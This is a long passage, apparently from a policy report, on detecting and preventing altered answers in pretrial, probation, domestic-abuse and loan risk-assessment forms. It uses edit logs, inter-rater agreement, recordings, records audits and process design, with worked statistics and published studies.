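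Moving the cut-off would be a good test of whether officers choose answers to reach a particular risk level. If an agency raises it from 5 to 6, the pivotal totals become 4 and 5, and any jump caused by this behaviour should move to those totals. Virginia's grid allows a similar test without a policy change, because the score at which it recommends detention depends on the charge. The 2-point drug answer decides the recommendation when the other items total 3 or 4 for a violent felony, 7 or 8 for a violent misdemeanour, and 9 or 10 for a non-violent offence. Drug use may differ between people with different charges, but if officers record it honestly, there is no reason for it to jump at a different total for each charge.

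### Differences between officers

An officer who enters "unemployed" by habit does it at every score, so the habit creates no jump for a test to detect. Comparing officers with one another can reveal these habits.

The analyst calculates the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance that lies between officers, for each item. If officers' interpretations affect the answers, judgement items should have a higher ICC than record items. Ideally, a rota assigns cases so that every officer sees a similar mix of people. The record items' ICC should then be close to zero, and a high ICC on a judgement item can come only from differences between officers. Without a rota, the record items' ICC gives a rough idea of how much the caseloads differ.

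In Myhill and colleagues' domestic-abuse data, all 27 questions had an ICC above 0.05 and 22 were above 0.10, a large effect by a common rule of thumb. The injury question's ICC of 0.07 is a plausible upper limit for the effect of ordinary differences between caseloads. The criminal-history question reached 0.27, even though police could have looked up the answer. An item belongs in the comparison group only if officers actually take it from the record. Items that software fills in automatically are the best choice.

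To test for bias against a group, which the ICC does not measure, the analyst can let each officer's answers depend on the person's group:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + uⱼ + (β₁ + vⱼ)·G

Here *p* is the probability of a "yes", and *G* is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. As before, uⱼ is officer *j*'s general tendency to record "yes". β₁ is the average difference between the groups, including any real difference in their circumstances, and vⱼ is how far officer *j*'s gap departs from that average. If vⱼ varies widely among officers on a rota, the officers differ in how they treat the two groups, because real differences between the groups would be much the same for every officer.

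The model does not detect bias that all the officers share. If every officer in the county doubts group B's accounts of casual work to the same degree, vⱼ is zero for all of them and β₁ includes the bias. Florida's strict officers were valuable because they gave Goncalves and Mello a benchmark from outside the group being tested.

### How many cases one officer needs

Officers in Myhill and colleagues' data completed an average of 38.5 forms in 38 months, about one a month. For an officer with 38 forms who records "yes" about half the time, the standard error is:

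SE = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 38) ≈ 8 percentage points

An officer who assesses 38 victims and whose true rate is 50% could easily record anything from 34% to 66% by chance. If half of the victims belong to each of two groups, the gap between the groups has a standard error of 16 points and would have to exceed about 32 points to pass the usual significance test. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap would require about 385 forms from each group, which would take the officer 64 years at one form a month.

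A few officers do have enough cases for a test. The busiest officer in this force completed 974 forms, and 21 officers completed more than 380. But an agency that tests only its busiest staff learns little about the others, who may have less practice and worse habits.

Testing everyone creates another problem. The force had nearly 3,080 officers, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 150 of them even if none treated the groups differently. Analysts can demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone, or they can shrink each estimate toward the average according to how uncertain it is. The officer's own figure gets this weight:

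weight = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + SE²)

Suppose officers' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of 50%. If an officer's observed rate has a standard error of 8 points, its weight is 100 / (100 + 64), or 0.61. An officer who records "yes" on 70% of forms then gets an estimate of about 62%. Shrinkage prevents many false accusations, but it also makes an officer with few cases and an extreme true rate look closer to average.

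Florida's traffic officers were easier to assess, with an average of about 720 tickets each. Goncalves and Mello left out anyone with fewer than 100 tickets, or fewer than 20 to either white or minority drivers. They found that even an officer's first 100 tickets were informative. Officers who ranked in the worst 2% on those tickets were still, on average, in about the worst 8% when ranked on all their tickets.

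An agency should not discipline an officer on the basis of 38 forms. If its officers have smaller caseloads, it can combine data from several judgement items or several years. It can also test a whole team, which may be enough to show that an item needs a clearer definition.

### Judges and defendants who pose the same risk

Altered answers also make the override gap unreliable, because it depends on the recorded score. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) developed a test of judges' decisions that does not use the score in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. It compares the release rates of white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, defined as whether they would miss court or be arrested again if released.

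The test requires only the average of this potential for each racial group, not its value for each person. Courts in New York City put judges on a rota, so judges who work at the same court and time see similar defendants. Like the study of judges' overrides in a mid-Atlantic city, this one used the most lenient judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone.

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants, and the estimated misconduct risk is 30% for the white group and 40% for the Black group.

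| | White | Black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would commit misconduct if released (estimate) | 300 | 400 |
| Would not (estimate) | 700 | 600 |
| Released, then misconduct | 180 | 220 |
| Released, no misconduct | 630 | 510 |
| Overall release rate | 81% | 73% |
| Release rate, people who would commit misconduct | 60% | 55% |
| Release rate, people who would not | 90% | 85% |

The overall gap is 8 points. It is 5 points both among defendants who would commit misconduct and among those who would not. The other 3 points reflect the difference in average risk. When the gap differs between defendants who would and would not commit misconduct, the researchers average the two figures, weighting each by that group's share of all defendants.

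Arnold and colleagues applied this to 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges from 2008 to 2013. Among cases at the same court and time, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. By the most cautious estimate, 4.2 of those points, or 62%, remained when comparing defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The share was 79% under two other ways of extending the trend to a judge who releases everyone.

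The researchers call this gap disparate impact, a term from US discrimination law for a practice that harms one group more than another without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intends it. The gap can come from judges who dislike Black defendants or wrongly believe that they are riskier. It can also come from judges who apply the same rule to everyone, if the rule relies on something like an old conviction that is more common among Black defendants and does little to predict their risk. Using a separate model, the researchers also found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race to make accurate predictions.

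For this reason the researchers did not adjust for criminal history or charge, except in a separate estimate. That adjustment shrank the gap by 0.7 points, because the disparity arose partly through those factors. Goh and colleagues' adjusted figure for New York measures only whether judges treated Black and white defendants differently when their cases looked alike on paper.

The estimate depends heavily on the average risk in each group. In the cautious version, average risk is 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants. The disparity would vanish only if the figure for Black defendants were 51.6%, which would nearly double the difference in risk between the groups. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of misconduct. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, the method will overstate their risk and understate the disparity. Counting only missed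 court dates, which avoids most of this problem, gave similar results.

As in the mid-Atlantic study, a judge with other legitimate aims could fail the test unfairly, but New York law required bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court.

With an average of about 2,200 cases per judge, the researchers could also estimate each judge's disparity. They estimated that 87% of judges disadvantaged Black defendants. The disparities were larger among stricter judges and smaller among newly appointed judges and those who saw a higher share of Black defendants. A judge's disparity in the first half of their cases predicted the disparity in the second half well, so the disparities did not just reflect runs of unusual cases.

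New York's judges received a release recommendation from a six-item checklist, but the test does not measure how often they overrode it. A court should therefore also calculate the override gap. If judges treat people with the same score alike but release Black defendants less often than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the problem probably lies in the score's weights or in the answers that officers entered. If there is an override gap but no disparate impact, the judges may be correcting a score that is unfair to one group.

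## Checking answers against logs, recordings and a second assessor

A jump in "yes" answers near a cut-off doesn't show whether the extra answers are false. To find out, an auditor has to compare the finished form with something else, such as its earlier drafts, a recording of the interview, an official record, or a second assessor's answers for the same case.

### What an edit log should contain

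An edit log keeps every answer an officer enters, including those the officer later replaces. For each entry the auditor needs the case, the item, the old and new answers, the time, the officer's login, and the score and risk level on the screen at that moment. The log should also mark which answers the software filled in, and nobody should be able to delete anything from it.

Suppose the officer in the invented theft case, where the record items add up to 3 points, left these entries:

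| Time | Entry | Score shown | Level shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:02:10 | Unemployed "yes", drug abuse "yes" | 6 | High |
| 10:02:31 | Unemployed changed to "no" | 5 | High |
| 10:02:44 | Unemployed back to "yes", drug abuse changed to "no" | 4 | Medium |
| 10:02:50 | Form submitted | 4 | Medium |

Removing the point for unemployment left the risk level at high, so the officer restored the point 13 seconds later and changed the drug answer instead. People correcting a mistake don't usually reverse the correction that quickly. Nobody phoned an employer in that time, but the final answers could still be right if the officer was rereading the interview notes.

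One log like this is weak evidence, so an auditor should look across many cases. Officers aiming for a particular level will edit more often when the first result falls on the wrong side of a cut-off, and will stop once the level changes. Honest corrections sometimes change the level too, so the auditor should compare edits that change the score by the same number of points. If these edits are honest corrections, those that cross a cut-off should be the officer's last edit about as often as those that don't.

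A log can also show whether officers who, like the one in Virginia, re-enter answers in borderline cases do so more often for one group than another. An officer might, for example, re-enter answers for 30% of borderline defendants in one group but only 10% in another.

### A bank that kept every attempt

No justice agency seems to have published an analysis like this, and the best evidence comes from lending. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. Loan officers entered each applicant's details, and software calculated a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and rejected anyone whose rating was worse than the cut-off. Officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the details and ask for a new rating. They made 442,255 scoring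 attempts in all.

The officers' bonus, worth up to a quarter of their fixed salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans but not on whether customers repaid. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but did not change the rating or bonus systems.

| | Cut-off 14 (2008) | Cut-off 11 (2009–10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average attempts, first rating just good enough | 2.09 | 1.93 |
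| Average attempts, first rating one notch too poor | 3.23 | 2.76 |
| Defaults within a year at the cut-off rating, one or two attempts | 7.09% | 7.83% |
| Defaults within a year at the cut-off rating, more than two attempts | 12.15% | 10.11% |

Officers made more rating attempts for applicants who had narrowly failed, and when the cut-off changed, they did the same for those who narrowly failed the new one. A first rating of 12 was a pass in 2008 but a fail in 2009, and officers made an average of 0.83 more attempts for applicants with that rating after the change.

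Among customers whose final rating just passed, those whose officers made many attempts defaulted more often than the others. Some of the extra attempts were presumably honest corrections, but if all of them had been, the two groups should have defaulted about equally often. At ratings two notches better, the number of attempts made almost no difference. The first rating also predicted defaults, but the improvement between the first and last ratings did not.

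In May 2009, an officer entered a €4,000 loan application for a customer with liabilities of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one notch short of the cut-off. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the liabilities to €10,000, which produced an 11. The officer then rejected the application manually and corrected the liabilities to €19,000, but the rating missed the cut-off again. The officer changed the liabilities back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

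The bank checked the documents for a random sample of loans. But while officers needed a document to add income, they could reduce a customer's recorded costs or debts by leaving some out. Defaults were higher where officers had reduced costs and debts, and where they had made their attempts in quick succession. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the study, found that manipulation was widespread among loan officers and estimated that the incentives behind it lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

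The researchers could see all this partly through luck. The bank's official systems deleted every attempt except the last, but one little-used risk management system kept them all, generally without the loan officers' knowledge. It also helped that the officers had a motive to alter applications in only one direction, and that every altered application that succeeded became a loan, so the researchers could observe whether the customer repaid it. By contrast, if a pretrial officer's harsher answer leads to detention, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come to court.

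A justice agency could therefore copy the count of attempts more easily than the loan-default test, but it could try a similar test with released defendants. If the changes were honest, defendants whose officers re-entered answers until the tool recommended release should miss court no more often than others with the same final score. The bank's figures can't be used to estimate how often justice staff re-enter answers this way, because pretrial officers earn no commission on releases.

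Even a complete log can't record changes an officer makes before typing anything. Among customers scored with the same number of attempts, those whose loan officer had more recent practice with the scoring system defaulted more often. Berg and colleagues suggest that these officers had learned to get the rating they wanted in fewer tries. An officer with a short points table could add up the points on paper and may need only one try. Officers who know about the log have a reason to work this way, so a clean log is weak evidence of honest answers.

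### Scoring the same person twice

A second assessor interviews the same person without seeing the first officer's answers and fills in the form again. The auditor then measures inter-rater agreement, which is how often the two give the same answer. Suppose that two officers answer the drug item for the same 100 defendants:

| | Officer 2: "yes" | Officer 2: "no" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer 1: "yes" | 15 | 10 |
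| Officer 1: "no" | 10 | 65 |

They agree about 80 people, but some of that is luck. Each officer says "yes" for 25% of defendants, and two people who answered at random at that rate would agree on 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75, or 62.5%, of cases. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. By a common rule of thumb, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer is rare. If each officer said "yes" for 10 of the 100 people and they never chose the same person, they would still agree on 80 people, but kappa would be −0.11.

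Kappa gives little idea of which officer said "yes" when they disagreed, which is where bias would appear. Suppose the table above is for group A. In group B, the officers agree on "yes" and on "no" about as often, but in 18 of the 20 disagreements the original officer said "yes" and the second assessor said "no". Kappa is 0.48, so agreement looks as good as in group A. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 2,500 audits. The auditor should therefore count the disagreements in each direction, separately for each group.

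Few agencies know even the simple agreement rate. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's brief *Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment* cites a review in which fewer than 4% of studies evaluating risk tools examined agreement between raters.

*Reevaluating inter-rater reliability in offender risk assessment* (van der Knaap, Leenarts and colleagues, 2012) reports one of the more realistic tests of agreement between assessors. In the Netherlands, 38 randomly chosen probation officers worked in pairs. The two officers in each pair separately interviewed the same people, 75 in all, and scored them with RISc, a Dutch points tool modelled on OASys. On a measure closely related to kappa, agreement was 0.68 for the total score and 0.78 for emotional wellbeing, but only 0.48 for family relationships and 0.43 for attitudes. The two interviews were 31 days apart on average,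 so a few of the disagreements may reflect real changes in the people assessed.

In a British study that van der Knaap and colleagues describe, 178 practitioners each scored OASys from one of three filmed interviews with actors. Agreement on the total score was about as good as in the Dutch study, but agreement on several sections was worse, even though everyone assigned to a case had watched the same interview. The Dutch officers knew that a colleague would repeat their work, which may have made them more careful than usual.

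The Dutch data support the claim that officers were fairly consistent, but not the researchers' broader conclusion that the information reaching judges was largely free from rater bias. Both members of each pair worked for the same probation organisation and could have shared its habits. The researchers also didn't report agreement separately by ethnic group, although 36% of the people assessed were of non-Western origin.

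American results are mixed. The Bureau of Justice Assistance reports an ICC of 0.65 for the LSI-R in one study. In studies of agreement, the ICC is the share of variance that lies between the people assessed, so a high figure is good, unlike a high ICC between officers. Values between 0.60 and 0.74 are conventionally considered "good". But when Duwe and Rocque compared hand-scored results from a Minnesota prison tool with scores that software took from records, agreement was in this range and the hand-scored version's AUC was 0.05 lower.

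### When both assessors lean the same way

Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, showed that telling assessors which side they are working for can be enough to bias their scores. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files of sex offenders, telling some that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts used two points-based tools: the PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist that relies heavily on clinical judgement, and the more structured Static-99.

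Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the only difference between the two sides was a meeting of about 15 minutes with a retired lawyer who posed as the attorney on the case. On all three main files, prosecution experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%. Static-99 scores showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

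The two groups' average scores differed by up to 0.85 standard deviations (the effect size, *d*). At 0.85, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time if the scores follow a normal distribution, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Because everyone scored the same files, differences between offenders can't explain the gap. The experts' experience and attitudes to sex offenders did not explain it either.

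Two prosecution experts might well have agreed with each other while both scoring too high. Two probation officers in the same office could do the same, because they share a manager and perhaps a view of which people deserve a chance. The effect may be smaller for pretrial and probation officers, who don't formally work for either side. But a second assessor from another agency, who doesn't know what result anyone wants, is still a better check than a colleague from the same office.

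The second assessor should also avoid relying on the first officer's summary. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge the credibility of an allegation of child sexual abuse. Being told which side had hired them did not significantly change their ratings, but those on the defence side gave more weight to evidence that undermined the allegation than those on the side of the accessory prosecution. A structured method for comparing explanations didn't remove this difference. Judging credibility differs from scoring risk, but an officer's notes could be selective in the same way, and a second assessor who worked from them would be relying on the same selection of evidence.

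### Recordings of the interview

A recording lets an auditor check the officer's answers without questioning the person again. The auditor should listen to it before seeing the form and mark each item as "yes", "no", "unclear" or "never asked", since officers sometimes enter "no" for questions they skipped. Researchers noticed DASH forms that did not match victims' accounts, but they had to rely on memory because they had no footage to check.

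Portland State University's *An Examination of the Inter-Rater Reliability and Rater Accuracy of the Level* shows on a small scale how to check answers against recordings. Four trained students scored the LS/CMI, a successor to the LSI-R, from nine audio recordings, and the researchers compared their answers with expert trainers' scores. The students' scores were fairly consistent on education, employment and family items, but less accurate and less consistent on criminal attitudes and companions. In *Oregon LS/CMI Assessment Final Report* (Radakrishnan, Campbell and colleagues, 2019), probation officers also said that attitudes and companions were hard to score despite annual training. On such items, an auditor with a recording may be no more reliable than the officer. Two people should therefore listen to each recording, and the agency should not accuse an officer over an answer on which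 the listeners disagree.

A recording can show that an officer skipped a question, but someone has to interview the person assessed to learn what the answer would have been. Officers may also fail to switch the camera on, and the missing footage is unlikely to be a random selection. The auditor should report how often footage is missing for each officer and each group, instead of replacing those cases with others without saying so.

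No police force or inspectorate appears to have published an item-by-item comparison of footage with risk forms. Recent work in England is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, recommended that London's Metropolitan Police review its domestic-abuse training (*Recommendation*, 2026). The review should consider whether the training is clear enough about completing risk assessments, adding at least five years of intelligence checks to the force's records, and recording body-worn video properly, all of which an auditor would need. Wiltshire Police now audits its investigations into violence against women and girls and gives officers feedback, but the College of Policing's *Auditing and assessing violence against women and girls (VAWG) investigations* (2026) lists the scheme as untested.

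### Official records

Some answers can be checked against data that the officer didn't create, such as payroll or tax records for employment and court data for missed hearings. Turner and colleagues did this when they compared answers to one DASH question with police records and found criminal records in many of the cases where the answer was "no".

The bank's experience suggests checking an answer whichever way the officer records it. An agency that asks for proof only when an officer records "employed" will miss false entries of "unemployed", just as the bank's document checks could miss debts that an officer left out.

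A mismatch may also occur because the record is wrong or incomplete. A man who does casual building work for cash will be missing from payroll data, and an auditor who trusted the data would count his truthful answer of "employed" as false. If cash work is more common in one group, the audit will be biased against that group. HM Inspectorate of Probation found that agencies share information inconsistently, so the officer may not have had access to the record. The auditor therefore needs to know which records the officer could see at the time of the assessment.

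### Drawing the sample

An agency can search its edit log for every case, but conducting interviews and reviewing recordings takes time. A full RISc assessment takes four to five hours, so 500 second assessments would take at least 2,000 hours. The auditor therefore needs a random sample to estimate how common altered answers are overall, plus extra cases near a cut-off to estimate how often officers alter answers that could change the risk level.

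The auditor should choose the extra cases by their total from the record items, which in the invented tool means totals of 2, 3 or 4. A sample of people with a final score of 5 would include those an officer had moved up to high risk, but not those moved down.

Suppose the county completes 10,000 forms a year, and 2,000 are in this range. The auditor checks 300 random forms from the whole county and finds altered answers on 24, or 8%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The auditor then checks another 300 from the 2,000 and finds altered answers on 60, or 20%. The auditor should report the two rates separately. Combining the samples would give 14%, nearly twice the county's estimated rate, because half the forms were deliberately drawn from the range where alterations were most likely.

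Comparing groups takes more forms. If officers altered answers on 15% of one group's forms near the cut-off and 25% of the other's, the auditor would need about 250 such forms from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Officers should not know which cases the auditor will check. The auditor should also draw the sample from arrests or emergency calls, not from completed forms, because a sample of forms leaves out people who were never assessed. If jail staff reported that a defendant in the sample declined the interview, the auditor can ask the defendant whether anyone offered one.

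## Ways to design the process when answers may be altered

An altered answer has usually affected someone's case by the time an audit finds it. An agency can also change the process so that officers have fewer chances or less reason to alter answers.

### Scoring from records in a central office

The most drastic option is to drop the judgement items and take scoring away from local officers. Kentucky does both by using the interview-free PSA and having staff in state-run call centres calculate the scores. Nobody can alter an answer about work or drugs because the PSA has no such questions. Jail staff also can't deprive a defendant of a score by falsely reporting that he refused an interview. Riley adds that a single office is easier to train and supervise than many local agencies.

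Riley expects central scoring to make answers more uniform, which is plausible, but she did not measure how consistent Kentucky's staff are. If a central office consistently misclassifies an offence as violent, every county gets the same error, although the state can correct it in one place.

Records have biases of their own. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups have committed the same kind of offence. Police patrol group B's neighbourhoods more heavily, so half of its offenders have a conviction, compared with a quarter of group A's. An item for past convictions then adds points for 200 people in group B and 100 in group A. The central office has scored everyone correctly, and an auditor who checked its answers against the records would find no errors.

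Dropping the interview also removes facts that could help a defendant. A man who has held a steady job for five years gets the same score as an unemployed man of the same age with the same record and charge. Riley notes that officers' judgement can be most useful in unusual cases, where the combination of facts was rare in the tool's underlying data. Kentucky's judges can still learn the omitted facts from pretrial officers' written reports, but officers can also exercise discretion again when writing them.

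Records are a poorer substitute for the interview at a domestic-abuse call. They predicted later violence better than the DASH answers did, but police may have no records of a couple who have never called before, and someone has to talk to the victim anyway to plan for her safety. The College of Policing does not believe that existing AI-assisted models can replace the first interview, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's statement *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* (2025).

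### Locking answers and separating roles

An agency that keeps the interview can stop officers from trying out different answers by requiring them to submit every answer before the software shows a score. The Virginia officer who tried out answers could still change them after seeing the recommendation. Any correction after submission would need a reason and a second person's approval, and the edit log would keep the original answer.

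Locking the answers before the score is shown stops officers from adjusting them by trial and error, but an officer who knows the points table can still add up the score beforehand. Locking also doesn't prevent habits such as entering "unemployed" by default, because they don't depend on seeing the score.

The main drawback is that honest corrections take longer. If an officer sees a payslip an hour after submitting the form and can't find a supervisor, the wrong answer may reach the judge. Spain could keep its 72-hour window for redoing the VioGén form and still prevent most trial and error by hiding the risk level until the officer submits the final version.

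In a stricter version, one person conducts the interview and records the answers, and another sees the score and makes the recommendation or decision. This should help most where the interviewer has a stake in the result, as a probation officer does when the risk level determines how much work the case will involve. It requires more staff, and the second person knows less about the case, which can make wrong scores harder to notice. The child-abuse screeners in Allegheny County noticed wrong scores because they had heard the call themselves. The second person should therefore have the recording or full notes, but should not be able to edit the answers.

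Separating the roles is harder when someone may need protection the same night. Under the College of Policing's March 2026 guidance, the first officer at a domestic-abuse call is likely to investigate, assess the risk and make the immediate safety plan. A specialist who reassesses the case later will take the first officer's grade into account. Where forces refer only higher-graded cases to specialists, victims whose danger the first officer understated are the least likely to get a second opinion. Sending specialists a random sample of standard-risk cases would show how often first officers understate the danger.

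### Hiding the weights

Locking works better if officers don't know how many points each answer is worth. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police planned to limit access to the details of their machine-learned tool for a similar reason. Secrecy is much harder to maintain for a points tool. If the score updates on screen, an officer can find each weight by changing one answer at a time. Even with locked answers, every finished form gives the officer an equation:

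S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈

An officer who sees the total scores from eight forms whose answers differ enough could solve for all eight weights in a tool like Virginia's. Showing only the risk level would slow this down, but colleagues can pool what they learn. The weights for the PSA and Virginia's tool are already public, so hiding the total scores would not keep them secret.

Keeping the weights secret also harms the defendant. Suppose the form in the invented theft case wrongly records the man as unemployed with a history of drug abuse, which gives a score of 6. His lawyer has ten minutes before the hearing, enough to dispute one answer. Correcting his employment status would lower the score to 5, which is still high risk, while correcting the drug history would lower it to 4, which is medium. A lawyer who didn't know the weights might well phone the employer, because a job is easier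 to prove.

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the secrecy of COMPAS's formula partly because the defendant could check the answers that went into it. But a defendant also needs the weights to know which answers are worth disputing. A reasonable compromise is to keep the weights off the officer's screen and give the defence the answers, weights and score once the officer has submitted the form. Officers will eventually learn the weights from these disclosures, so hiding them will hinder manipulation only slightly at best.

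### Clearer questions: the DARA questionnaire

Better question wording can reduce differences in interpretation, which locking and secrecy do not address. Myhill and colleagues concluded that DASH suits specialist support workers better than police officers during a crisis. Some of its questions combine two ideas, which encourages officers to paraphrase. A "yes" or "no" also means little without written detail.

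The College of Policing simplified the questions in DARA, which asks victims how often they experience particular kinds of abuse. A victim whose former partner stalks her, but not "constantly", can report how often it happens instead of answering "no". DARA also has no scoring system, so officers have no official number of "yes" answers to aim for.

Sussex, West Midlands and Humberside police piloted the questionnaire in 2017. When the College of Policing launched it nationally, it reported a 38% increase in the proportion of officers who reached the same decision about risk as an expert (*Police better equipped to spot controlling behaviour*, 2022). According to the College's notes for journalists, this is a relative increase and comes from one force. The underlying rates are in an earlier news report, *Five forces to test new domestic abuse risk assessment tool* (Root, 2018).

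| Force | Agreement before the pilot | Agreement during the pilot | Change | Relative increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West Midlands | 53% | 73% | 20 points | 38% |
| Sussex | 57% | 71% | 14 points | 25% |

These are substantial improvements, although officers still disagreed with the expert in more than a quarter of cases. DARA may not have caused all of the improvement. In *Domestic abuse risk assessment*, Wire describes a pilot in which some areas of each force used the new form while comparison areas kept the old one. The forces did not assign areas at random, and the published percentages compare each force before and during the pilot without showing what happened in the comparison areas. Officers may also have taken more care because researchers were watching some of their assessments.

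The percentages also measure agreement about the level of risk, not whether the recorded answers matched what the victim told the officer. The experts were researchers, according to Root, and their evidence included case files. If a researcher graded a case from a file with altered answers, those answers could have skewed both assessments toward the same grade.

Myhill and colleagues report that officers in the pilot recorded controlling behaviour more often with DARA, but did not always then grade the risk appropriately. This is a candid admission that improving the form has limits, since Myhill worked for the College and helped to evaluate the pilot.

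In 2018 the College planned a second test in five forces to see whether the results held up elsewhere, but its findings do not appear to be public. Recent changes in English forces could provide better evidence. Devon and Cornwall Police (2025) switched from DASH to DARA on 30 June 2025. Birmingham City University's *Expert warns DASH questionnaire only offers 'snapshot' of risks* reports that more than half of forces were still using DASH, according to a BBC request for information. An analyst could measure how much the answers to comparable questions depend on the officer before and after each switch, using forces that kept DASH as a comparison.

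DARA has a narrower scope than DASH. In *Risk pathways and our position on DASH*, SafeLives objects that DARA is only for the police and does not cover honour-based abuse. Most other agencies use DASH, so a victim may have to answer two questionnaires, and the agencies have to reconcile different answers. SafeLives helped develop DASH and has a stake in its survival, but these are real drawbacks.

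SafeLives' chief executive blames officers' values and behaviour for DASH's failures, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Britain reassesses 'flawed' domestic abuse risk tool* (2025). But the same officers recorded injuries much more consistently than harm to other people, so the subject and wording of a question probably matter too. The charity was working on a government project to examine how to review and rewrite DASH.

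### Recording the source of each answer

A form can also require the officer to record where each answer came from. This can work badly if the software makes one answer easier to give than the others, as the death of Bethany Fields shows. She reported her former partner to West Yorkshire Police in August 2019, and he killed her about a month later. An IOPC investigation found that the officer had taken notes and a witness statement from her but never compared the statement with her DASH answers. If he had, he should have recognised that she was potentially at high risk.

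The force's software required an explanation for "yes" or "other", but apparently not for "no", so "no" took the least work. Officers could get past the requirement by typing a full stop. The IOPC recommended routine audits to find single-character explanations, and the force planned to check samples of forms.

A short list of sources would be harder to evade than an empty text box. For every "yes" or "no", the officer would choose from options such as "person told me", "document seen", "police record" and "my inference". At five seconds per question, this would add a little over two minutes to DASH's 27 questions. An officer could still choose a false source, but an auditor could ask to see any document the officer cited. The agency should not treat "person told me" as a weak answer, because that would disadvantage people who do casual work without paperwork.

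Forms also need an option for questions the officer did not ask, so that these aren't recorded as "no". However, according to Reuters, the IOPC found in the Fields case that a third option, such as "don't know" or "other", made officers less likely to pin down a potential "yes". A vague third option lets officers avoid an awkward conversation, but leaving it out encourages guessing. Separate options for "not asked", "would not answer" and "did not know" would show which happened, and the first two could prompt someone else to follow up.

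In a points tool, the software can work out whether the answer to a skipped question could change the risk level. Suppose the man in the theft case has 3 points from his records and job status, but the officer never asked about drugs. His score is either 3 (medium risk) or 5 (high risk), so someone should ask him. If his record gave him 0 points, his score would be 0 or 2, and he would be low risk either way.

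The agency also has to decide how to score an answer that is still missing after follow-up. Adding no points gives officers an easy way to lower someone's score by leaving the question out, while adding the full points penalizes the defendant for the officer's omission. Reporting both possible risk levels to the judge is more honest, though a cautious judge may use only the higher one.

### An open way to disagree

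Officers who think a score is wrong have less reason to alter answers if they can disagree openly. Strict limits on overrides have drawbacks, even though probation officers' overrides usually made predictions worse. Officers can get round a limit like Virginia's by altering answers, and the mid-Atlantic bail study suggests that a quota would restrict the best decision-makers as much as the worst.

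An agency could instead allow any override that comes with a specific reason, then regularly check overrides against outcomes and compare override rates between groups at the same score. In the invented county, this would have kept the 20-point override gap visible. The agency also has to act on what it finds, because the 200 people in group B would have stayed under unjustified supervision until someone did.

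Officers sometimes change a grade or an answer to get someone a service, even though they agree with the assessment of risk. In Myhill and colleagues' study, for example, some officers raised a grade to get a family bereavement support. If officers could request support directly, they would not need to exaggerate the danger. Similarly, a probation officer could request drug treatment without raising a person's risk level. But agencies use these grades to ration scarce services. An agency that stops doing so will need another way to decide who comes first, and officers may exaggerate there too.

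Monitoring also has drawbacks. Riley warns that suppressing discretion requires closer surveillance of officers and reduces their autonomy, and she cites research linking empowering frontline staff to better results and more responsive service. But the American survey of community corrections staff linked compliance to both monitoring and fair treatment, which suggests that monitoring can work if staff consider it fair.

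The officer who assessed Bethany Fields was not considered capable of independent patrol until almost six months after her death, and he barely knew who his supervisor was. The IOPC held the force responsible for his lack of training and supervision, and agreed to management action instead of formal discipline. An edit log would not have replaced the experienced colleague he needed to read the form with him.

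An agency should tell officers what it records and first use the results to improve questions and training. If officers expect a log to be used mainly for discipline, they will learn to work out scores on paper, where the log can't record what they try.

### Algorithms that adjust their advice to the judge

A newer proposal leaves the decision to the judge but changes the advice. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) analyses an algorithm that learns how a particular decision-maker responds to recommendations, then distorts those recommendations to offset any bias. The work is theoretical, and Xu and Dean did not test the algorithm on real judges.

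In their main example, the algorithm recommends a value *n* between 0 and 1, where higher is more favourable, and the judge's decision *y* follows this rule:

y / (1 − y) = δ × [n / (1 − n)]^γ

A judge with δ above 1 is more lenient than the advice, and δ can differ between groups. If γ is below 1, the judge responds too weakly to differences in the advice. To get the decision it considers ideal, *m*, the algorithm solves the equation for *n*:

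n / (1 − n) = [(m / (1 − m)) / δ]^(1/γ)

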